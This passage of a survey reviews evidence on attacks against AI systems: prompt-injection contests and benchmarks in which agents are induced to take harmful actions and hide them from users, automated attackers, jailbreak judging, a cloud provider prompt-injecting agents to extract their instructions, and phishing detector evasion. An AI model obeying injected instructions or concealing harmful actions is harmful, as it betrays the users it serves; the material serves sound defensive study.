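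In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. The table shows the most and least robust models. The third row is an estimate, calculated by dividing the first row by the second.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
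| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Harmful actions that also met the requirements for the reply | 24% | 53% |
| Attempts that led to a harmful action | about 2% | about 16% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

Opus 4.5 therefore performed the harmful action at about four times its headline rate. Concealment matters if the user could still undo the damage, but a transferred payment or a leaked file may be impossible to recover even if the agent admits to it. The last row also looks much worse than the first because the successful attacks, half a per cent of about 12,000 attempts, broke a third of the scenarios.

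Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to such attacks, because entrants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An outsider would usually know much less. But the rates average over all entrants, including beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

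Attacks that beat a weak model transferred poorly to a strong one. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the contest. A transfer attack on an agent may therefore require a surrogate at least as robust as the target.

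The number of successes also overstates how many different weaknesses the entrants found. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted as new. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The number of distinct methods is probably more informative to a defender than the total.

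### One attempt and many

Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks used in its contests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's tests of the new model, uses this benchmark to compare models. The version in the September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

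Earlier Claude models did much worse. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. The last column of the table uses the formula for repeated attempts, which assumes the attempts are independent.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
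|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The rows come from different tests, so they give only a rough picture of progress. Repeated attempts helped the attacker in every row, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others.

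The results for Opus 4.5 also show how much the choice of attacks matters. Its attack success rate was 0.5% per attempt in the contest, which counted every failed attempt, and 4.7% on a benchmark of strong attacks.

A benchmark can also change after a model has been tested on it. After Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, and Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. By then the benchmark had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, which most likely explains the increase. Comparing a new model's score with an old model's published score would therefore make the new model look worse than it is.

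Fable 5.1's 1.0% is very low. Anthropic reports 9.2% after 15 attempts for the most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. But an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes instead of retrying against one person. If each agent that reads it has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect one success. Whether that success matters depends on what the agent can do, which is a question for risk scoring.

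### What a stronger attacker achieved

Gray Swan's benchmark reuses attacks that people devised for other models. Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then had it make 200 attempts per scenario against newer models. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training Shade for longer and on more varied attacks.

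The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios (out of 40) with at least one success. All the models used extended reasoning. The probes are an extra safeguard that inspects tool outputs before the model acts on them.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
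| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

On the same scenarios, Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5 against the earlier attacker but slightly less robust against the stronger one. A weak attack can make an agent look safe, just as it can an image classifier. VentureBeat reports that in an older test, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, but this may have been due as much to a weak attacker as to a robust model.

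The probes reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. A safeguard like this is valuable against someone who gets one chance or risks discovery with every attempt, but it achieved very little against an attacker who can make 200 attempts unnoticed.

Anthropic regards this test as far more generous to the attacker than real life, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a good reason not to treat 57% as a forecast. However, an attacker can subscribe to a popular agent and practise on their own account, where there is no victim to raise an alarm. The remaining uncertainty is how closely the victim's set-up resembles the attacker's.

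The results for Fable 5.1 also show that a safeguard against misuse by the user exposed the user to attacks by others. The model's classifiers look for dangerous requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, and when one flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded only on those requests, not on any of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

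This does not prove that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted every attack, because the classifiers did not reroute requests at random and may have sent the more effective attacks to Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with rerouting switched off.

Attacks succeeded much less often outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In a test of agents that use a web browser, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. None succeeded with Anthropic's strongest protection, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous commands. Anthropic had developed these browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so this result is weak evidence that the protection would stop attacks designed to get past it.

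Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Whether a jailbreak produces anything useful

Jailbreaks usually produce no payment or email that a program could check. Researchers at first searched the model's reply for set phrases, and now mostly ask another language model to judge whether the reply is harmful. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several faults in these judges. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Souly and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 with their StrongREJECT benchmark. An attack may also fool the judge. And if a defence filters replies with a model similar to the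 judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful replies, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score without being effective.

Judge errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and that the judge correctly flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. It will report about 29 successes, or 2.9%, when the true rate is 1%. More than two thirds of the reported successes would be errors. The same judge would distort the measured rate much less if half of the replies were harmful. As models improve, researchers therefore need more accurate judges to keep their results equally reliable.

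The 2026 contest still used a language model as a judge. The model scored each final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and an attack passed only if it scored above 7 on all of them. The organisers chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. In most scenarios a program separately checked the harmful action, so the judge's errors could change the headline rates but could not make a harmless action count as a success.

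A reply on a forbidden subject may still be wrong or too vague to use. This is difficult to check directly, because few people are qualified to judge dangerous technical advice and testing it could be dangerous. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. Researchers can then jailbreak the models and count the correct answers. The jailbroken models were often less accurate than the original models.

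The size of that loss depends on the model and the attack. An attack that disguises a question may make it harder to answer, but a more capable model may lose less accuracy. Measurements from 2025 therefore justify testing usefulness separately, but they are a poor estimate of how useful a jailbroken model would be in late 2026.

A 2026 dispute concerned the same distinction. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company also found no sign in recent usage that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content, SecurityWeek reports.

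Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its first point is a good reason to check which model answered, particularly in a product that reroutes requests. Its second point uses a stricter definition of success than many researchers do, because it requires an attack to give someone a dangerous ability they did not have. Public information does not meet that requirement, but it can count if success only means making the model discuss something it should refuse.

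### Are these attacks harder to study than attacks on images?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on the security of language models may be making even less progress than earlier work on images, for three reasons. The problems are harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal meaning and there is no natural perturbation budget. They are harder to solve, because text changes in whole words or characters, which makes gradients much less useful for finding the worst case. They are also harder to evaluate, because judges make mistakes and companies update their models without notice, so others cannot repeat an experiment.

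They also discuss four replies:

- **Researchers are finally working on the real problem.** Small changes to images were always a simplified test, and language-model attacks are difficult because real security is difficult. Rando and colleagues accept that studying real vulnerabilities is valuable, but want papers to say whether that is their aim or whether they are trying to advance scientific understanding, which needs well-defined problems.
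- **Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent.** An image classifier has to recognise cats in some pictures and not in others, whereas a model should never give certain information. The difficulty is that an attacker can split a forbidden request into several harmless-looking questions.
- **Layers of protection may be enough.** Rando and colleagues agree that these protect users, but object that complicated, secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.
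- **Newer models are harder to attack.** This may be true on average, they reply, without much improvement in the worst case.

Their argument is strongest for jailbreaks. Prompt injection often has a clear goal, as they acknowledge, and AgentDojo's checks measure whether an attack achieves it about as objectively as a label measures an image classifier's error. The remaining difficulty is finding the strongest attack. In early 2025, they noted that people still found better attacks than automated methods did. Shade's results suggest that automated attackers have since become much more effective, although Shade also draws on human insights and was trained on the test scenarios.

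In 2026 tests, Fable 5.1 resisted almost every known attack on Gray Swan's benchmark. In a coding scenario, it resisted 99.7% of attackers who had 15 attempts. But the stronger version of Shade succeeded in more than half of its attempts on a different set of coding scenarios. Protection against familiar attacks has clearly improved, though the worst case is still bad for at least some products. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

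Publishing results with and without each safeguard shows how much that safeguard contributes, which partly answers the objection to layers. Outsiders still cannot repeat every comparison. For instance, Anthropic tested its browser agent with the probes switched off, but its customers cannot switch them off.

### Demonstrations, criminal tools and a company's prompts

Researchers have repeatedly shown that attacks work on agents people already use. In July 2026, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser. Another poisoned an agent's memory, the notes it keeps for later tasks. A planted note can keep influencing the agent after the user closes the page or email it came from, so a test that ends after one task could miss the harm.

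These demonstrations were all by researchers, but criminals are also interested. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. This is evidence of intent and investment, but we can't tell from it how many victims there have been.

A case from December 2026 fits neither group. Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider, had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for their operating instructions and for data from the computers they ran on. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop.

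The purpose may have been defensive, but attackers use the same method, and an agent that complied could have disclosed its user's private data. Alibaba Cloud also had easier access to agents than most attackers do, because an agent that uses an online service has to read what the service sends back. The provider can include instructions in that response without a stolen password or a disguised email.

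## What real attackers have been seen to do

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, often with access that a criminal would struggle to get. Criminals also attack deployed models, but they may use quite different methods. Apruzzese and colleagues called their 2022 paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients". In a talk the following year, they said the idea came partly from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

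The case made in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" rests on three claims: simple methods work, they take fewer resources than optimised ones, and recorded incidents include few optimised attacks. In an optimised attack, an algorithm searches for the change that best fools the model. Not all of these algorithms use gradients as PGD does, so an attacker could run an optimised attack such as Square Attack and still fit the paper's title.

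### Simple methods and what they cost

A 2020 malware contest supports the claim that simple methods work. Entrants first built detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malicious files and wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless ones. The winning detector, which included a layer to detect people probing it with repeated queries, stopped 77% of the malware that attackers later submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their malicious programs past every detector. Apruzzese and colleagues report that these attackers embedded each program inside another one, without complex optimisation.

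Contest detectors are easier to evade than commercial products, but simple methods can work on commercial products too. In the MiniMal tests, the ordinary compression program UPX got nearly as many malicious files past Avast as an attack researchers designed for the purpose.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a public exchange in July 2022 that the expensive part for attackers is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature that would give them away. Optimising an adversarial example, Berlin said, "is not the expensive part". Berlin predicted that if criminals used the published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block the attacks within hours and the criminals would have to rewrite their tool.

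Battista Biggio, who co-wrote *Wild Patterns*, had said earlier in the exchange that a search over realistic changes to a program could still find blind spots in a complex system. Biggio agreed with Berlin that getting past a real antivirus product is more complicated, and said the aim had only been to show that some detector designs are much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two were discussing different attackers. A company worries most about attacks on thousands of customers, while many researchers assume an attacker who strikes rarely and tries not to be noticed. Berlin's argument is strong against the first kind of attacker, but someone who needs to get only one file into one company may not care that Sophos would recognise the method the same day.

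The effort an attack takes also depends on the target. In the Gmail study, the attacker could easily compute gradients because Google had published the weights of a model it was using.

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports about AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence that any incident had involved adversarial examples of the kind researchers make. In 2020, the research company Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples.

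### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

A public database contains only what people chose to report, so Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's private records. The company's phishing detector combined several image classifiers, which identified logos, compared pages visually and detected forms for entering passwords. It gave each page a score, blocked or allowed the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to human analysts.

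In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs. Of the pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites, it marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The detector had marked the other pages they reviewed as uncertain for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo or a background that changes often, as Netflix's does.

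The table shows what the phishers had done. The numbers add up to more than 100 because some pages used several tricks.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Using several forms or images | 10 |
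| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising words such as "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Many of these tricks interfere with the software that reads text in images. If the software can't read the company's name, the detector may not identify which company the page is imitating. On one page, attackers asked for a "Passwrd", which a person would understand but a search for the correct word would miss.

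About 2% of the inspected pages, 100 in all, looked like attempts at evasion. If the uninspected half was similar, the detector's uncertain pages that month included about 200 such attempts. Some may not have been deliberate, since a phisher who copies a small logo and enlarges it will also produce a blurry logo. All 100 pages had reached a human analyst, so they show what made the detector less confident, but not what got past the company's whole system.

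### The pages that nobody inspected

The main weakness of this evidence is that the sample leaves out pages that fooled the detector completely. Such a page would have received a confident "harmless" score, so no analyst would have seen it. The sample may therefore miss optimised attacks. PGD, for example, keeps raising the model's loss for as long as it can, which may push a page far past the point where the detector is unsure.

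Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose phishers make 1,000 pages with simple tricks and 100 with optimised attacks.

| Detector's response | Simple tricks | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently blocks the page | 850 | 0 |
| Sends it to an analyst | 100 | 2 |
| Confidently allows it | 50 | 98 |

Optimised attacks would account for 98 of the 148 pages that got through, or about two thirds. But the analysts would see 102 pages, only two of them optimised, and might reasonably conclude that such attacks hardly matter.

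Some optimised attacks could still easily end up in the uncertain pile. They look for the smallest change that works and stop just after the model's answer flips, so the resulting pages would sit close to the detector's threshold. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that attacks of this type are infrequent, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of attacks that aim for high confidence.

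Inspecting screenshots by eye can also miss changes, because an attacker may make them too small to see. An ordinary-looking page that was hard for the detector to classify, for no obvious reason, would have been a clue to such changes, and the list of tricks has no category for pages like that. But an attacker could also use an algorithm to choose how much to blur a logo, and the page would look as if someone had guessed.

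Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that the only way to be completely certain how a page was made would be to ask the attacker. They end their paper by conceding that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients", and in their talk they answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### A larger collection of phishing pages

One way to get around the selection problem is to collect pages that people have reported as phishing and check which ones a detector misses. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this with 451,514 pages reported between July 2021 and July 2023. The collection includes pages that a detector would have confidently allowed.

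They tested seven research detectors, including Phishpedia, which finds the logo on a page and compares it with a list of known logos. If the logo matches a company but the web address does not belong to that company, Phishpedia reports phishing. It cannot make this comparison on a page with no logo. The table shows the percentage of phishing pages that three logo-based detectors caught and the percentage of legitimate pages they wrongly flagged.

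| Detector | Known companies, original logo list | Known companies, updated list | All companies, updated list | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 65.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 0 |
| Phishpedia | 74.5 | 88.0 | 70.5 | 16.2 |
| Involution | 81.3 | 84.8 | 66.7 | 4.0 |

Phishpedia missed about 79,800 pages that imitated companies on its original list. Adding newer versions of those companies' logos reduced that number by about 42,200, or more than half. The phishers behind those 42,200 pages may simply have copied a company's current logo, which the detector did not yet have, without trying to evade detection. A count of missed pages therefore greatly overstates the number of attacks on a model.

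Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand. They found that phishers removed logos or changed their colours, imitated the look of legitimate sites, and exploited the order in which a detector runs its checks. PhishIntention, for instance, looks for a form that asks for a password, so a phisher can evade it by leaving the form out. To test invisible changes to logos, Ji and colleagues made the altered logos themselves with published attacks.

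Both studies found that simple, visible tricks are common, and the second is much less exposed to the problem of confident mistakes. But it includes only pages that somebody recognised as phishing and reported. The researchers' software could open only 6.1 million of the 15.7 million reported addresses, and they kept only groups of more than 20 similar screenshots. The study would probably have missed a distinctive page built to trick one person. The criminals were also trying to get past whichever commercial products their victims used, not these seven research models.

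A phishing page has to convince a person as well as a detector, and a missing logo might put people off. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes a study comparing how people respond to phishing pages that have evaded detectors and to other phishing pages. It notes that technical papers usually stop once the detector has failed, and it treats the question in its title as still open.

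### Crimes, demonstrations and leaks

An attack on facial recognition is a clearer example of a crime. In 2018, two fraudsters got past a facial recognition system used by China's tax authorities, according to Eykholt and colleagues. They used a deepfake app to turn high-quality photographs of real people into lifelike images, then fed these into the system through a modified phone that bypassed its own camera. The system accepted the false identities, which the fraudsters used for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices.

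This attack met all five conditions for causing harm. The fraudsters could reach the model, their images were good enough, the model accepted them, the tax system acted on the result, and the fraud was worth the effort. Eykholt and colleagues call it closer to brute force than to a sophisticated attack but still count it as real evasion. The modified phone was at least as important as the images. Training the face model to resist small pixel changes would not have stopped the fraudsters from replacing the camera's picture.

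Eykholt and colleagues took the case from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. They discuss three others from the collection, none of them a crime. Two are the demonstrations against Proofpoint's email filter and Kaspersky's malware detector. The third is a leak at Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police and other agencies. Researchers found its source code and passwords on a badly configured server. A criminal could have used them to download information about the model and prepare an attack, but the paper describes no attacker.

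The number of entries in an incident collection is therefore a poor measure of crime. The AI Incident Database also covers subjects such as discrimination and misinformation, which may involve no attacker. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 of the database's incidents to 47 AI companies, but that total does not separate evasion from other failures.

More recent evidence is mainly about language models. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, found a growing number of reported AI incidents in the OECD's monitor. Many involved language models and agents, and a significant share were related to security. Some had an official vulnerability number, which confirms that a product had a flaw but not that a criminal used it.

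In 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues still describe documented attacks on AI in operation as relatively few. They say attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, and have not yet used optimised attacks on a large scale. Their sources for this are Apruzzese and colleagues and the 2024 survey by Grosse and colleagues, so it repeats the earlier evidence and should not count as a second finding.

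### What researchers have studied instead

Researchers could be expected to study the methods criminals use, such as blurring logos. To see what they did study, Apruzzese and colleagues selected the 88 papers mentioned earlier from 1,549 that appeared at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About half of these 88 concerned evasion.

Of the papers, 89% studied only deep learning, although many companies use simpler models such as decision trees. Most (63%) dealt with images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Among the 20% that tested real systems, none tested one that hides its reactions from ordinary users, as Facebook's spam defences do. More than a quarter of the papers did not mention costs. Three gave an attack's expenses in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

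Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be perfectly sound, but it is misleading to treat the papers together as a picture of what criminals do. The share of papers on images also fell from more than 75% in 2019 to about 50% in 2021.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* uses a later collection of 359 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. That is about 72 papers a year, compared with 29 in the earlier review, partly because the later collection covers a broader subject. The paper used the collection to check a list of vulnerabilities, so the count doesn't show whether researchers now test real systems more often.

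Incentives may explain some of the gap. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that attacks are easier to publish than defences. An attack paper only needs to show one failure, perhaps under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks on many models. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from security conferences, the ratio was 2.10 to 1.

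The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 papers on attacks and 5 on defences, while another, on mathematical proofs of robustness, cites 19 on attacks and 162 on defences. If a paper is counted each time a review cites it, the ratio is 1.40. Leaving out the first review lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out the second raises it to 1.92. The figure for security conferences is more convincing because all four of the leading ones have more papers on attacks than on defences.

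Zhang acknowledges that a literature weighted toward attacks could also be appropriate if researchers still need to learn how systems fail. That argument is more persuasive for AI agents than for image classifiers, which researchers have been attacking since 2013.

### From few reports to low risk

It is tempting to conclude that optimised attacks carry little risk because so few appear in the records. For that to follow, victims would have to notice most attacks, recognise how the attacker made them, and tell someone. If these things happen with probabilities $d$, $r$ and $s$, then $N$ attacks produce on average

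$$N\times d\times r\times s$$

public reports. If each probability were 10%, only one attack in a thousand would become public. There could be 3,000 attacks and still a 5% chance of no reports at all. If each were 50%, one attack in eight would become public, and just 24 attacks would be enough to make complete silence about as unlikely. Nobody has measured these probabilities for attacks on models, but there are reasons to think that some of them are low.

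Attacks are difficult to recognize because the altered input does not show how it was made, and because staff need to know what to look for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 24% of the practitioners interviewed had not heard of any of several common attacks on machine learning, including evasion and poisoning. These practitioners would probably record a successful evasion as an ordinary error. Appel also notes that practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft than about evasion, the main subject of research.

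Practitioners' concern about attacks is a poor substitute for reports of them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 security conference. It found that concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The p-values for work experience were 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning. These fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but the difference between them is tiny, particularly with so few people. Even a much larger survey of concern would not show who has been attacked.

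Zhang points out that companies have little reason to publish how they protect their models, and a company that has been fooled has at least as much reason to keep quiet. This silence makes attacks look rarer than they are, although research papers may make them look more dangerous than they are in practice. These biases can't be assumed to cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either.

Regulation may lead to better records. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to be reported, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the main requirements for those systems have been postponed until December 2027 or later. The Act's minimum storage period for logs is six months, so an investigator who learns of a new kind of attack after a year may find that the logs have been deleted.

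Despite all this, the evidence favours Apruzzese and colleagues on what attackers usually do. The researchers easily found simple tricks in the phishing detector's private records, and companies' reluctance to disclose cannot explain that finding. The evidence is much weaker on how often optimised attacks occur. It also gives no reason to think that evasion in general is rare or harmless, because a trick as simple as blurring a logo can still make a detector fail.

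It also doesn't show that attackers will keep using the same methods. They choose methods partly by cost, and AI agents are making it cheaper to adapt published attacks and produce many variations, the engineering work that Berlin considered expensive. Attackers also change methods when an old one stops working. Spammers added visual noise to their images after filters learned to read them, and phishers were still blurring logos in 2022 for much the same reason. If detectors learn to recognize blurred logos, phishers may first remove the logos altogether. They would have little reason to compute a gradient until simple tricks like that stopped working too.

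## Turning attack results into engineering risk

To decide whether a defence is worth buying, an engineer needs to know the attack's success rate and estimate how many people will try it, how many attempts will get through the rest of the system, and how much each successful attack and the defence would cost.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. An online shop refunds customers who upload a photograph of a damaged item. An image model decides whether the item is damaged, and the system either pays at once or passes the claim to staff. A fraudster with an undamaged item alters its photograph so that the model classifies the item as damaged. In a test of the model alone, this works 60% of the time.

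The shop expects 10,000 such attempts a year. Applying the 60% rate to all of them would give 6,000 fraudulent refunds, but the model's error is only one of the conditions for harm.

| Condition | Chance, if the earlier conditions hold | Attempts left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim passes the account checks and reaches the model | 50% | 5,000 |
| The altered photograph survives resizing and still shows the item | 40% | 2,000 |
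| The model classifies the item as damaged | 60% | 1,200 |
| The system pays without human review | 50% | 600 |

Multiplying the four percentages gives 6%. Each fraudulent refund costs the shop $250 ($200 for the item and $50 for handling), so the expected loss is $15 per attempt, or $150,000 a year.

The remaining condition, that the result is worth the attacker's effort, affects the number of attempts. An attempt with a 6% chance of gaining $200 is worth $12 on average. If it costs the fraudster $2 in time and new accounts, the attack is profitable. If the shop could raise that cost above $12, a fraudster who knew the odds would stop, even though the model would be no more robust.

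The shop considers two defences. A robust model would lower the error rate under attack from 60% to 20%. It would cost $60,000 a year, plus another $60,000 because its lower accuracy would cause 6,000 more wrong decisions on honest claims, at $10 each. The shop could instead have staff review more claims, which would lower the share paid automatically from 50% to 20% and cost $50,000.

The robust model would prevent $100,000 in fraud losses but cost $120,000, while the extra review would prevent $90,000 and cost $50,000. On these figures, the shop should choose the review.

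The number of attempts is usually the least certain figure, since hardly anyone has measured how often attackers target models. The engineer can instead calculate how many attempts would justify each defence, because judging whether attempts exceed a threshold is often easier than estimating their number. The robust model saves $10 per attempt, so it pays for itself above 12,000 attempts a year. The extra review saves $9 per attempt and pays for itself above about 5,600.

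### The easiest route and the trouble with averages

The calculation so far assumes that fraudsters alter pixels. They could more easily submit a picture of somebody else's broken item. If 90% of these pictures are usable and the model classifies 90% of them as damaged, with the other rates unchanged, about 20% of attempts succeed. The table adds each defence's cost to the remaining fraud.

| Defence | Total cost if fraudsters alter pixels | Total cost if they use pictures of real damage |
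|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | $506,250 |
| Robust model | $170,000 | $626,250 |
| More human review | $110,000 | $252,500 |

The robust model does not prevent the easier attack, because a picture of a broken item contains no adversarial change. Human review reduces losses from both attacks. An engineer should therefore base the decision on the attack that is most profitable for the attacker, and repeat the calculation for each proposed defence, because blocking one attack may only lead attackers to switch to another.

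Averages cause a different problem. The percentages in the first table are conditional, meaning that each describes only the attempts that got past the earlier steps. Suppose the engineer measures the account checks and the automatic payments separately and finds an average of 50% for each. Behind those averages, old accounts pass the checks 90% of the time and skip human review 90% of the time, while for new accounts both figures are 10%. If half of the attempts come from each kind of account, the chance of getting past both steps is

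$$\frac{0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1}{2}=0.41$$

Multiplying the averages gives only 0.25, which puts the yearly loss from altered photographs at $150,000. The true loss is $246,000. At that level, the robust model would save $164,000, more than it costs. If fraudsters learn to use only old accounts, the loss rises to $486,000.

Multiplying the average success rates of each step understates the risk when attempts that succeed at one step also tend to succeed at the next. It overstates the risk in the opposite case, for example if the changes that best fool the model are also the most likely to ruin the photograph. An average can also hide a reliable attack. In the tests of stickers on road signs, only 6.67% of all runs succeeded, but two combinations worked every time.

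### How FRAME ranks attacks

Many engineers have no measurements for these steps. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a method that uses a questionnaire and published attack results instead. It works as follows:

1. Someone who knows the system answers questions about its task, data and model, and about one chosen attacker, such as a customer or an employee. They rate from 0 to 1 how easily this attacker could do things such as alter inputs, and how serious different kinds of harm would be. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system.
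2. For every attack on a fixed list, a table prepared with expert help gives the conditions the attack depends on and the harms it causes. The software multiplies the ratings for those conditions to get a feasibility score. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, takes logarithms and rescales the results to between 0 and 1.
3. The software estimates a success rate from a database of published attacks. If no record matches the attack and system exactly, it uses looser matches and gives them less weight.
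4. Feasibility multiplied by the success rate gives a likelihood for each version. The software combines the two likelihoods, multiplies the result by an impact score and by 10, and caps it at 10.
5. The software ranks the attacks, and ChatGPT writes a scenario for each of the top five.

With a digital likelihood $L_d$, a physical likelihood $L_p$ and an impact $I$, the score before the cap is

$$10\,I\,\big[1-(1-L_d)(1-L_p)\big]$$

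An attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 70%, an impact of 0.9 and no physical version scores about 5.0. Some attacks score zero automatically, such as one that needs the model's probabilities when the attacker can see only the model's decisions.

The paper's formula for impact seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts each harm's severity from one and multiplies the results, so impact falls as the harms get worse, but according to the text it should rise. For severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.1. The intended formula probably subtracts this product from one, which would give 0.9 and make impact rise with severity.

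The scores are also not probabilities. Taking logarithms shrinks large differences in feasibility. If the lowest feasibility is zero, which the software replaces with, say, one millionth, a drop from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the rescaled score only from 1 to 0.82. The rescaling also appears to be relative to other attacks on the same system, in which case the easiest attack gets a feasibility of 1 however well protected the system is. So a score of 6 does not mean twice the expected loss of a score of 3, and scores for different systems are hard to compare.

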